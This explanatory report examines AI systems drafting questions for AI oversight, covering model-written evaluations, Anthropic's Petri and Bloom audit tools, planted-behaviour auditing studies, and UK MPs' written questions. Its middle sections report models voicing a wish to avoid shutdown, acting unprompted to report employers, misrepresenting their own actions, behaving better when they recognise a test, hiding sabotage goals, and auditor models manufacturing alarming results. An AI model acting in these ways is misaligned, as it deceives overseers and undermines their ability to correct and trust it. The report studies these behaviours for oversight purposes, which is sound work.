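# When overseers let AI systems draft the questions used to scrutinize AI

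## What does a question-drafter decide?

AI overseers examine AI systems, and the companies that build them, to find out whether the systems are safe and lawful. They include company testers who check a model before its release, government evaluators, outside auditors, and legislators who question companies and ministers. Much of their work consists of asking questions, whether by typing a test prompt into a model, staging a situation to see how the model acts, interviewing a company's engineers, or tabling a parliamentary question. Overseers have begun to let AI systems write the first drafts of these questions, which saves time and may also change what they examine, for better or worse.

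Some of these questions have the force of law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind a chatbot, to hand over information. According to the Commission's page *Article 91*, a request must give its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. Officials choose which information to ask for. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

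British regulators already have AI tools that can draft text. DRCF (2026), a forum of four UK regulators with digital responsibilities, reports that all four have given their staff AI productivity tools and that the competition authority uses AI agents to search online shops for hidden charges. The forum's examples do not include drafting questions for AI developers, so that use is plausible but undocumented.

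### Coverage and narrowing

The target model is the AI system under examination, and the drafter is the AI system that proposes the questions. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), which describes an early tool for testing language models, also had to distinguish the two, because one language model was under audit while another, inside the tool, suggested the tests.

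Coverage is the share of the matters worth examining that a set of questions reaches. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supplies two sets that can be used to define it: the behaviours and capabilities relevant to the situations under assessment (R), and those that evaluation has adequately characterised (A). Coverage is the size of their overlap divided by the size of R. In a questionnaire to a company, R also includes matters of conduct, such as how the company guards the model against theft. Nobody has a complete R for a new model, so researchers measure against a stand-in, such as a taxonomy of harms or a list of topics agreed by experts. A simple share also weights every matter equally, which no regulator would do.

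Narrowing is a loss of coverage caused by the overseer working from the drafter's questions. Identifying it requires a comparison with what the same overseer would have asked, in the same time, without the draft. A gap in an AI-drafted list is not by itself evidence of narrowing, because research communities leave large gaps even when no regulator is using an AI drafter. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped public benchmarks, the standard question sets for testing models, onto the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the AI Act. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the totals for 194,955 questions. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% went to the tendency to hallucinate (to present falsehoods as fact), 31.2% to reliable performance, and none to evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026),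 a separate analysis of 210 safety benchmarks, found that most test predefined types of risk with triggers fixed in advance.

### The decisions inside a set of questions

A question-drafter decides which subjects the questions cover. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* notes that when officials ask a chatbot to summarise a policy area, the answer already reflects choices about "what to show, what to leave out". Asking thorough questions about some subjects does not make up for omitting others. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In English the model gave no unsafe responses. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the same requests drew 35 unsafe responses out of 375. Software did both the translating and the grading, so the exact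 rate is uncertain, but a tester who used only the English requests would have missed the problem.

The drafter also decides how to word a question, which is a separate choice from its subject. "Does the model ever mislead users?" and "How do you prevent the model from misleading users?" are about the same subject, but only the second presupposes that the developer prevents this.

Someone then decides which of the drafted questions to keep. Deleting or selecting questions can't add anything the draft left out, but asking for more questions or writing one from scratch can.

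The last choice is what to follow up, which depends on answers the drafter does not yet have. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, for example, an overseer might ask which requests the developer tested. AI systems can help at this stage too. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), a study of interviews about what a piece of software should do, survey respondents read one turn of an interviewee's speech and two possible follow-ups, one by a human analyst and one by the model GPT-4o. They chose the model's question in 87 of 128 pairs when asked which better avoided a given interviewing mistake. This is good evidence about single questions, but it does not show whether the interviewer should have pursued the point at all or moved on to another.

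Drafting also differs from answering, which the target model does, and from grading, which means judging whether an answer reveals a fault. An AI may do any of these jobs, and in some AI-run audits it does nearly all of them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit system for a shopping assistant that assigned each job separately. One AI agent proposed test prompts, which the human auditor could choose, edit or ignore. Another flagged possible failures for the auditor to confirm, a third drafted the report, and a fourth grouped the finished reports. Only people decided how to continue a conversation and which failures mattered. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the shopping assistant ran on Gemini 2.5, so the jobs can be distinct even when the models doing them are nearly the same. The distinction matters for tracing errors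 because someone can reread a transcript to find failures that were miscounted in grading, but a subject left out of the draft produces no transcript to check.

### Twelve questions for a developer

The following case is invented. A regulator may put twelve questions to the developer of a new model, and an official with one afternoon for the job asks a chatbot for a draft. It returns these:

1. Which kinds of harmful request does the model refuse?
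2. How often does it refuse them in your own tests?
3. How do you check whether users can get round a refusal by rewording the request?
4. Which outside testers have tried to get round refusals, and what did they find?
5. How often does the model refuse harmless requests by mistake?
6. Do refusals hold in languages other than English?
7. How did you remove personal data from the training material?
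8. Does the model treat users differently by sex, race or age?
9. How often does the model present falsehoods as fact?
10. How do you protect the model's files against theft?
11. Which copyrighted works did you train on, and with whose permission?
12. What do you tell customers about the model's limits?

Each question on the list is clear, relevant and worth answering in full, so an official who goes through them one by one will find little to object to. Yet the first six all concern refusals, while the other six cover one subject each. No question asks how the developer's own staff use the model before its release, when it may already be writing the company's code. This omission is realistic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied safety-engineering methods to this kind of internal use and identified hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks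 do not address. If the matters worth examining are the seven on the list plus internal use, the draft covers seven of the eight but devotes half its questions to refusals.

Reading the questions one at a time cannot reveal repeated or missing subjects, because each question can be clear and relevant even when the set has poor coverage. Repetition is easier to find. An official who writes a subject beside each question will write "refusals" six times. A missing subject won't appear in these notes, so to find it the official needs to compare the draft with a second list, drawn from memory, a colleague or a published taxonomy. Sharpening question 3 or deleting question 5 improves the draft but does not add the missing subject.

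Test designers call these two standards face validity and content validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines face validity as whether a test looks at first sight like a valid measure of its subject, and content validity as whether its tasks represent all the important aspects of that subject. The invented draft has good face validity but weaker content validity. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, describes content validity checks on model-written questions as crucial but rare.

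A real study resembles the invented case. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of 514 AI technologies from news articles and asked for one harm from each. They rated 511 of the 514 harms "very plausible", but GPT-4 covered some subjects much less than the news articles did. Problems of AI governance made up 7.2% of the harms in the articles and 0.8% of GPT-4's, while economic harms made up 9.9% and 24.5%. GPT-4 produced nothing on AI-generated content or the safety of autonomous systems, though the articles had only about ten and six items on these. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from another company, also produced nothing on governance or AI-generated content, which suggests that asking a second chatbot may not supply the missing subjects. Two models that the researchers had trained further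 on news coverage produced harms in all ten categories. All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may not have the same gaps.

Whether the invented draft narrowed the regulator's scrutiny depends on what the official would have written alone. An official who had just read about internal use might have covered all eight matters, in which case the draft reduced coverage by one. A newcomer might have covered only five, in which case the draft raised coverage to seven, with internal use still missing. Or the official might have remembered internal use and forgotten only copyright, in which case the draft left coverage at seven but the regulator learned about copyright instead of internal use.

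### Two expectations

Drafts may narrow scrutiny because people tend to edit the list they are given, especially if it looks complete, instead of thinking up their own. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to identify the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had generated. They mostly grouped and deleted topics and ended with 12, while the pair without a list ended with 27. GPT-4's list had missed five of the 20 topics on which all four experts later agreed, including policing and surveillance. With only two people in each group, the experts themselves may explain the difference as much as the list does, and a longer list may just divide the same topics more finely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* raises the same concern about its own use of a language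 model to generate candidate accident scenarios, acknowledging that such help "can skew which scenarios and patterns get considered".

Drafts might instead widen scrutiny by giving people who are short of time or expertise questions they would not have thought of. Doctors have tried a similar approach with question prompt lists, which suggest things a patient may want to ask. Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists*, found 57 studies of them. An Italian oncology guideline, *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, cites a review in which patients given such a list asked significantly more questions in four of six trials. In one trial, *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, the extra questions were especially about tests and treatment, and adding coaching did not increase the number further.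 However, chatbots did not write these lists, and patients who ask more questions do not necessarily cover more subjects.

Two workshop studies on AI risk address this question more directly. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) had 54 people work in teams to brainstorm the effects of AI systems. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI help listed 48% more impacts, but much of the increase was in benefits and remedies, and risks rose only from 80 to 96. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, risks rose from 42 to 46. The risks that the teams thought of themselves were also more systemic than the AI's, which mostly concerned what the model can or cannot do.

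Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, gave six teams of young chatbot users a starting list of risks from an AI system and five teams a list from AI practitioners. Teams given the AI system's list went on to find an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Because every team had a list, the result favours the AI system's drafts over the practitioners' but doesn't show whether either is better than starting without one. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the AI system simulated a network of people with a stake in the product, because a single model tends to fall back on generic risks such as privacy and bias.

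Both expectations can hold within the same group. When Park and colleagues gave 71 students AI help with an audit, the average number of attack strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3, but six students said the suggestions pulled their later prompts towards the same pattern. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the overseer's expertise, since a draft can give a novice more new ideas but is more likely to displace an expert's own.

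Direct evidence on AI oversight comes from tests that language models wrote for AI developers, legislators' early use of AI for parliamentary questions, experiments with auditors who received AI-drafted prompts, and comparisons of how models score on tests they wrote themselves. The rest of the evidence comes from other fields. Survey researchers have measured how wording affects answers, and psychologists have studied whether people notice what a list omits. Other researchers have studied automation bias in people who check a machine's work, meaning the tendency to follow an automated aid and search less for information that contradicts it. Political scientists have studied agenda-setting, the influence over which matters a body considers at all. These findings apply to a regulator using a chatbot only to the extent that the tasks are similar. Patients given a prompt sheet, for example,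 can usually book another appointment to ask what they missed, an option regulators usually lack.

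## How do AI developers use models to write tests, and what have the tests found?

AI developers test new models on thousands of questions, which take people a long time to write. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had language models write the questions instead. Tests made this way are called model-written evaluations. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They produced 154 sets of questions, each testing for one tendency, such as holding conservative political views or wanting to avoid shutdown.

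### Yes-or-no questions

For 133 of the sets, the researchers began with a few words describing a person, such as "is agreeable" or "subscribes to Christianity". They had one model write 5,000 statements that this person would agree with and others would not, and another 5,000 that the person would reject. A second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, estimated how likely each statement was to have the right label. The researchers kept no more than 500 statements of each kind, choosing those with the highest estimates. They then asked the model being tested whether it would say each one.

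Paid raters checked samples from every set. They gave the questions an average of 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, and a majority of three raters agreed with the label 95.5% of the time. These are good scores for face validity, since the raters mostly judged one question at a time. The raters had more reservations about variety. Most questions tested a strong version of the behaviour, and some sets were repetitive. Perez and colleagues partly attributed this to the second model, which was meant to filter out bad questions but sometimes favoured the most typical examples. It therefore also removed unusual questions before any person saw the set.

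Vague instructions caused a different problem. The researchers asked for statements that a follower of the philosopher Derek Parfit would reject. The model wrote many that almost anyone would reject, such as support for slavery, so the questions could not be used to distinguish a follower of Parfit from anybody else. A quick look at the output was enough to catch this.

The researchers tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They took existing survey questions, written by people, on politics, philosophy and language research, and put a short model-written biography of the user in front of each. The largest model tested gave the answer that suited the user more than 90% of the time on philosophy and language research, and smaller models did so less often. Larger models also more often gave answers expressing a wish to gain resources or keep their goals.

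Further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models helpful, made them more likely to say that they did not want to be shut down and less likely to endorse harming people for a good end. Perez and colleagues warn against taking such statements at face value, because a model may write "I desire wealth" only because those words are likely to come next in the text.

In one case they could also easily check coverage against an outside list, the occupations in the US government's labour statistics. An older test of gender bias had 60 sentences about people at work. Researchers spent 40 hours building filters, and a model expanded the test to 3,000 sentences covering nearly every occupation on the list. The two versions gave similar results, but the longer one had smaller margins of error.

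### How Petri runs an audit

Developers use yes-or-no questions to learn how a model describes itself, but they also want to know how it behaves over a long conversation, or when it has a task and access to files and email. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for staging such situations.

A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language brief on what to investigate. *Petri Concepts*, from Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, works through one of the seeds that come with the tool. The brief is to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and does not realise it, and to see whether the target model will support irrational or destructive plans.

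An auditor model turns those few lines into a scene. It writes the target's system prompt, the instructions that a business would normally give its chatbot, and invents any software tools the scene needs. Then it sends the first message. In the worked example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The auditor model then responds to each of the target's replies, for up to 30 turns by default.

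The auditor model can also rewind the conversation. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point and ask only for help with a spontaneous road trip, without mentioning the savings account. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, so it can check whether the target's caution depends on one alarming detail.

After the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores the target on dimensions such as sycophancy, citing the messages behind each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the scenario was plausible. People can then sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones. Anthropic recommends doing this as well as tracking the scores.

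People choose the subjects, the scoring dimensions and the models for each job, and they interpret the transcripts. The auditor model words the questions and chooses the follow-ups, whereas Park and colleagues' audit system left the follow-ups to people. Nobody reads thousands of transcripts, so the judge model's scores largely determine which ones a person opens.

### The pilot and the whistleblowers

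Anthropic's pilot tested 14 leading models from several companies with 111 seed instructions covering deception, sycophancy, encouragement of users' delusions, help with harmful requests, self-preservation, power-seeking and cheating on tasks. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5, but the company added that the comparison was harder to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

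Several models also tried, without being asked, to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Anthropic had seen this in its own Claude 4 models, and Petri let it look for the cause in models from different companies. Researchers gave the target model a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of misconduct in the files. They then removed one feature of the scenario at a time.

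Removing the model's permission to act on its own reduced whistleblowing most consistently. GPT-5's average score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Scores also fell, though less consistently, when senior managers were not complicit or when the misconduct was harmless. Yet some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that they were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. The tool made these variations easy to run, but the researchers had to come up with the idea of removing the harm.

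In its announcement, Anthropic says that 111 scenarios are too few to explore many unusual cases, and that current AI auditors fundamentally limit the tests. It also says that turning behaviour into numbers leaves out part of what the company wants from a model.

### From 111 scenarios to more than a thousand

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions in January, bringing the total to 181. The new seeds cover topics including collusion between AI agents, private information that could clear someone of blame, and access to a second model with no safety training. Anthropic says most of the work on seeds goes into brainstorming a broad list of behaviours and situations, and its staff draw on real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. This brainstorming largely determines what the tests cover, and Anthropic's advice describes people doing it.

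The January version also tried to make scenes look less artificial, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Another model checked each of the auditor's moves and sent implausible ones back for rewriting, while researchers revised the old seeds by hand. Together the changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models also became less likely to take drastic action unprompted. The transcripts suggest that researchers had hidden the temptations so well among ordinary material that some models never noticed them, so those models' better scores came partly from the test no longer measuring how they respond to temptation.

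Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that the tool would be independent of any AI company. By its account, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The version that the institute's red team and Meridian Labs develop together has more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. An add-on reduces how much the auditor model has to draft. It tests the target inside a real coding product, using the product's own system prompt and tools instead of invented ones, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*.

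Anthropic's internal audits are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's method, reports about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions and 2,300 sessions for each model. Anthropic features the results prominently when it releases a model. It called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit and later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse.

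Models' awareness of being tested remains a problem at this scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Adding scenarios would not settle this, because the model might recognise those too.

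OpenAI relies on questions for only part of its evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Monitoring real use can catch misbehaviour in situations no test writer thought of, but somebody still has to define misbehaviour for the monitor.

### Models that write the scenarios too

Writing seeds by hand limits how fast an audit can grow, so developers have begun to automate it. Bloom, a tool for this purpose, came out in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. It now works with Petri, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains the process. A person describes a behaviour in ordinary language, such as the model validating a user's fantastical beliefs, and chooses how many scenarios to produce. The software analyses the description, then writes the seed instructions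 and a scoring guide for the judge model. The person can edit the scenarios before the audit starts.

| Decision | Yes-or-no sets | Petri | Petri Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to test | People | People | People |
| Statements or scenarios | Model | People | Model, with optional human edits |
| Wording put to the target | Model | Auditor model | Auditor model |
| Follow-up questions | None | Auditor model | Auditor model |
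| Scoring standard | Label set by the brief | Built-in list or people | Model |

Bloom comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours, so an overseer need not describe one. Meridian Labs recommends it for exploring one kind of behaviour in depth, and ordinary Petri for testing a particular situation that the tester already has in mind. Bloom's many scenarios therefore add depth more than coverage. In the sample commands, Claude models write the scenarios, conduct the audit and score it. This raises the separate problem of self-bias, the advantage a model may have on a test it wrote or graded.

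### The argument from volume

The first argument that AI drafting widens scrutiny is that it lets testers run many more sessions. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every hundred sessions. A tester who runs 50 sessions has about a 40% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once, while a tester who runs 2,300 is almost certain to see it. The real odds are lower, because sessions that share a scenario are not independent. Few companies could pay people to conduct 2,300 long conversations with every new model, so the realistic alternative to an AI-run audit is often a much smaller one.

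Using models also makes testing faster. Anthropic says that Petri lets a researcher test an idea with a few minutes of hands-on work, since the software builds the scenario and analyzes the results. Researchers can then try hunches that would not have justified a week of preparation. The tests cover more subjects as a result, even if the auditor model produces no original ideas, because the researchers supply the extra subjects.

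Large audits also produce findings that nobody set out to look for. While reading transcripts for the January release, Anthropic noticed that xAI's Grok 4 would act on its own initiative and then, when questioned, misrepresent what it had done. The judge model had scored initiative and deception separately, so its scores did not show the combination, which appeared more often in Grok 4 than in any other model Anthropic tested.

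However, if none of the scenarios would bring out a behaviour, the chance of finding it is zero whether the audit runs 50 sessions or 2,300. A low score can mean either that the model behaves well or that the audit never put it in the relevant situation. Anthropic says its own scores depend on what proportion of the seeds could provoke the behaviour, and it calls that proportion "largely arbitrary". It therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

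Researchers can tell what an audit misses only if they already know what there is to find. So they have trained models to misbehave in particular ways and then audited them.

### Audits with a known answer

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They ran a version of Petri on these and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models, and classified all five correctly.

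The auditing agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its questions had drawn out clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their hidden goal, and the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged it. But the averages obscured this evidence because all five models also misbehaved in many minor ways. The researcher found it by opening the transcripts with the worst scores. An overseer who reads only the report can therefore miss evidence that a model's questions have drawn out.

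This test was easy in one respect, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

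With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it unusual ways to question the target, such as having the target continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. These techniques made no difference on their own, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. But when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for text continuation, success rose to 58.0%. The same approach raised success to 53.2% when the target wrote the user's side.

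This is the most direct evidence that AI drafting can widen what an audit finds, because the investigator was the same in both conditions and the answers were known. For example, the investigator rarely discovered the target's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by talking to it. But when the investigator had the target write users' messages in bulk, the target kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated staff from different AI companies, and it found the bias in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

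The gains were largest for models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles a fault that arises by itself.

The researchers also tried to help the investigator in a different way. They ran Petri on every model with its standard seeds and let the investigator read summaries of the 50 most striking transcripts. Its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, though the summaries helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, the investigator recognised a model that gave in to mistaken users. But it did so in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, for a model that withheld information to protect animals.

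Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator probed the target about a third as often when it had read the summaries as when it hadn't. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its probes to check ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when working alone. Petri's standard seeds focus on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and the investigator adopted that focus. This is narrowing in the strict sense. However, the investigator was an AI model, and it read reports of earlier questions and answers, not a draft list. A human auditor might rely on such reports more or less than the model did.

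*AuditBench* used the first version of Petri. An overseer can replace Petri's standard seeds, as *Distill to Detect* (2026) did when looking for hidden preferences in models. According to the paper, the standard set would under-report these preferences because it targets misconduct, and neither the auditor nor the judge had instructions to look for odd preferences. *Distill to Detect* used five new seeds and a new scoring method, and kept the rest of the software. Writing those seeds depended on already knowing what kind of thing to look for.

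Researchers are now also training auditor models to ask better questions. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor model for conversations that scored as concerning, or for correctly naming a planted behaviour. The model learned to manufacture alarming results and to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. False alarms were rare because half of its training cases had no planted behaviour.

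## What happens when legislators use AI to draft questions?

The evidence on AI drafting in parliaments consists of counts of questions, testimony from politicians and officials, and results from software designed to detect AI-written text. Researchers can't run the kind of experiment on a government that they can run on an AI model, where they plant a fault and see whether an audit finds it. The best-documented case is the UK House of Commons, where MPs can put written questions to ministers and receive written answers on the public record. The number of these questions has doubled, and some people in government suspect that chatbots have contributed to the increase.

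### The rise in written questions

MPs tabled an average of 296 written questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, according to *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a submission by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. In the second half of 2024, just after a general election, the average was 317. It rose to 451 in the first half of 2025 and 604 in the second.

The House of Commons Procedure Committee, which reviews how the House works, held hearings on the surge between April and June 2026. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), clerks from the Table Office, who check and edit the questions, said that 500 or 600 a day now felt normal and that they had recently handled 800 in one day. The inquiry's page, *Written Parliamentary Questions*, listed no report by late July.

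The Hansard Society gives seven possible causes of the increase in MPs' questions but does not estimate how much each contributes. One is AI, which lets MPs and their staff research and draft questions faster. MPs also employ more staff than they used to, can submit questions online, and feel pressure from social media to look busy. Clerks may be letting more questions through, poor answers may provoke repeat questions, and a few MPs may account for much of the increase.

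Some of these explanations can be checked against the figures. The growth was not confined to the ten busiest MPs, who asked 22.4% of the questions in the first half of 2025 and 22.6% in the second. Questions that cite an earlier answer and ask for more rose from 5.4% of the total in late 2024 to 6.8% in late 2025. They account for about 1,400 of the 16,000 extra questions, though this count misses any that MPs reworded without citing the first answer.

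Clerks used to query 25% of questions but queried only 15% in the 2024 to 2026 session. Even if MPs had previously dropped every question the clerks queried, the fall in the query rate would have raised the number tabled by only about 13%. Much of the doubling therefore remains unexplained. AI may have contributed, but these figures don't show that it did. MPs also tabled far more early day motions (short formal statements of opinion), and the Hansard Society suggests that the two increases may have a common cause. AI can draft both, but new MPs who want to show that they are active would also produce more of both.

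### Suspicions and denials

In January 2026, Sky News' *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year* made public the accusation that MPs were using AI to draft questions. Unnamed government sources thought MPs were doing this in two ways. An MP with a general interest in a subject might ask a chatbot for ten questions about it, while an MP who wanted to submit more questions might ask for some across many areas of policy, leaving even the choice of subjects to the chatbot. The sources inferred this from how obscure, generic and varied the questions were, and no MP Sky News interviewed admitted to it.

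Ministers have been more cautious in public. Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, told the Procedure Committee that AI "may be one reason" for the increase, but he offered no evidence and also mentioned inexperienced MPs and the old opposition tactic of wearing ministers down. The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) reported that Commons clerks blamed AI, but the two senior clerks who appeared before the committee that week did not, even when a member asked them about trends behind the rise.

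The Procedure Committee questioned six backbench MPs on 3 June. It asked five whether they used AI to draft questions, and all five said no. Ben Obese-Jecty, who had reportedly asked more questions than any other MP, said he keeps a list on his phone and can write a question faster than he could teach a chatbot the style that clerks require. Edward Morello, whose chief of staff writes most of his questions, also thought writing the prompt would take longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrat chief whip, had told the committee in April that nobody on her front bench used AI for drafting and that she was not convinced it was a factor.

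These denials deserve some weight, because the witnesses included two of the most prolific questioners in the House. Obese-Jecty tabled 1,683 questions in the second half of 2025, up from 150 a year earlier. However, the witnesses made their denials in public after months of accusations, and they could not speak for all of the more than 500 MPs who tabled questions in that half-year. An MP may also not know how a researcher produced a draft.

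Requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask public bodies for information, offer a partial comparison. In *Written Evidence submitted Ben Worthy, Birkbeck College, University of London (WRP 25)*, Worthy (2026) describes his survey of the council officers who handle these requests. The officers estimated that people had used AI for 5% of requests in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Worthy distinguishes between using AI to tidy a request and making a request only because AI prompted it. Warren Seddon of the Information Commissioner's Office, which hears complaints about refused requests, told the Procedure Committee that about 12% of people in a recent poll said a chatbot had prompted them to make one. Complaints to the office rose by 40% in a year, and Seddon thought AI was probably the reason but had no direct proof.

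Members of the public have more to gain from this help than MPs, who have staff and a library of specialists. The comparison makes it plausible that AI contributed to the surge in written questions, but cannot show how much.

### What an AI detector can show

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI use in the texts themselves. They took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available. A language model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new text from the summary. The researchers trained a detector for each language on the originals and the AI versions. The detector gives every word and pair of words a weight and adds up the weights, so a reader can see which words or pairs led it to flag a passage.

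The detector correctly classified 95% of British paragraphs that were not used to train it, but it wrongly flagged 6.2% of those written by people. The researchers reduced such errors in recent texts by excluding paragraphs of fewer than 30 words and those the detector classified with low confidence.

| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| British, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
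| British, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earliest figures reflect false alarms, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Later figures are well above that level, so the growth is probably real. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

The British result is seriously limited as evidence about MPs because the texts were written statements, which government ministers make to put official business on the record, as UK Parliament's *Written ministerial statements* explains. Suvanto and colleagues' description of the data shows this, but they call the texts motions when they give their results. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026), and Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) also reported the result as a finding about MPs' motions. The British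 figures probably measure drafting by ministers and their officials, who answer questions, rather than by the MPs who ask them. The Swedish texts were motions, meaning proposals from members of parliament, so they provide better evidence that legislators use AI to write.

The same method would be less reliable for written questions. Detectors make more mistakes on short texts, and many questions are a single sentence. This detector would have skipped a question that the Conservative frontbencher Alex Burghart put to the Cabinet Office about an ethics inquiry, because it is only 28 words long. Clerks also edit questions into a standard form, which may remove signs of who or what wrote them. Users can also disguise AI text. When the researchers asked a chatbot to make one flagged passage sound more human, the detector narrowly classed the new version as human.

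Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not show whether the MP or a chatbot thought of a question's subject, which is the most important point. An MP may have thought of the subject and used a chatbot only to phrase the question, or may have taken the idea from a chatbot and written the question by hand.

### The clerks' duplicate finder

The Table Office began using AI itself in May 2026. A new feature in its editing software searches earlier questions and lists any that are at least 80% similar to the one a clerk is checking, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). The clerk decides whether the new question breaks the House's rule against repeating questions that ministers have already answered. If it does, the clerk contacts the MP, who usually withdraws the question. MPs may ask again if circumstances have changed.

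On one day the feature helped clerks find that seven of an MP's 16 questions repeated ones the MP had asked in recent weeks or months. Clerks had previously relied on older search tools and their own memories. The feature only produces a list, and people decide what to do with it. A Conservative source nevertheless complained to The Spectator that AI was now stopping questions.

The clerks' judgement matters because a similarity score cannot show whether similar questions are careless repetition or serve a purpose. Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat, told the committee that she asks seemingly identical questions about different periods to follow a trend. Morello said his office sometimes gets a proper answer only on the third or fourth wording.

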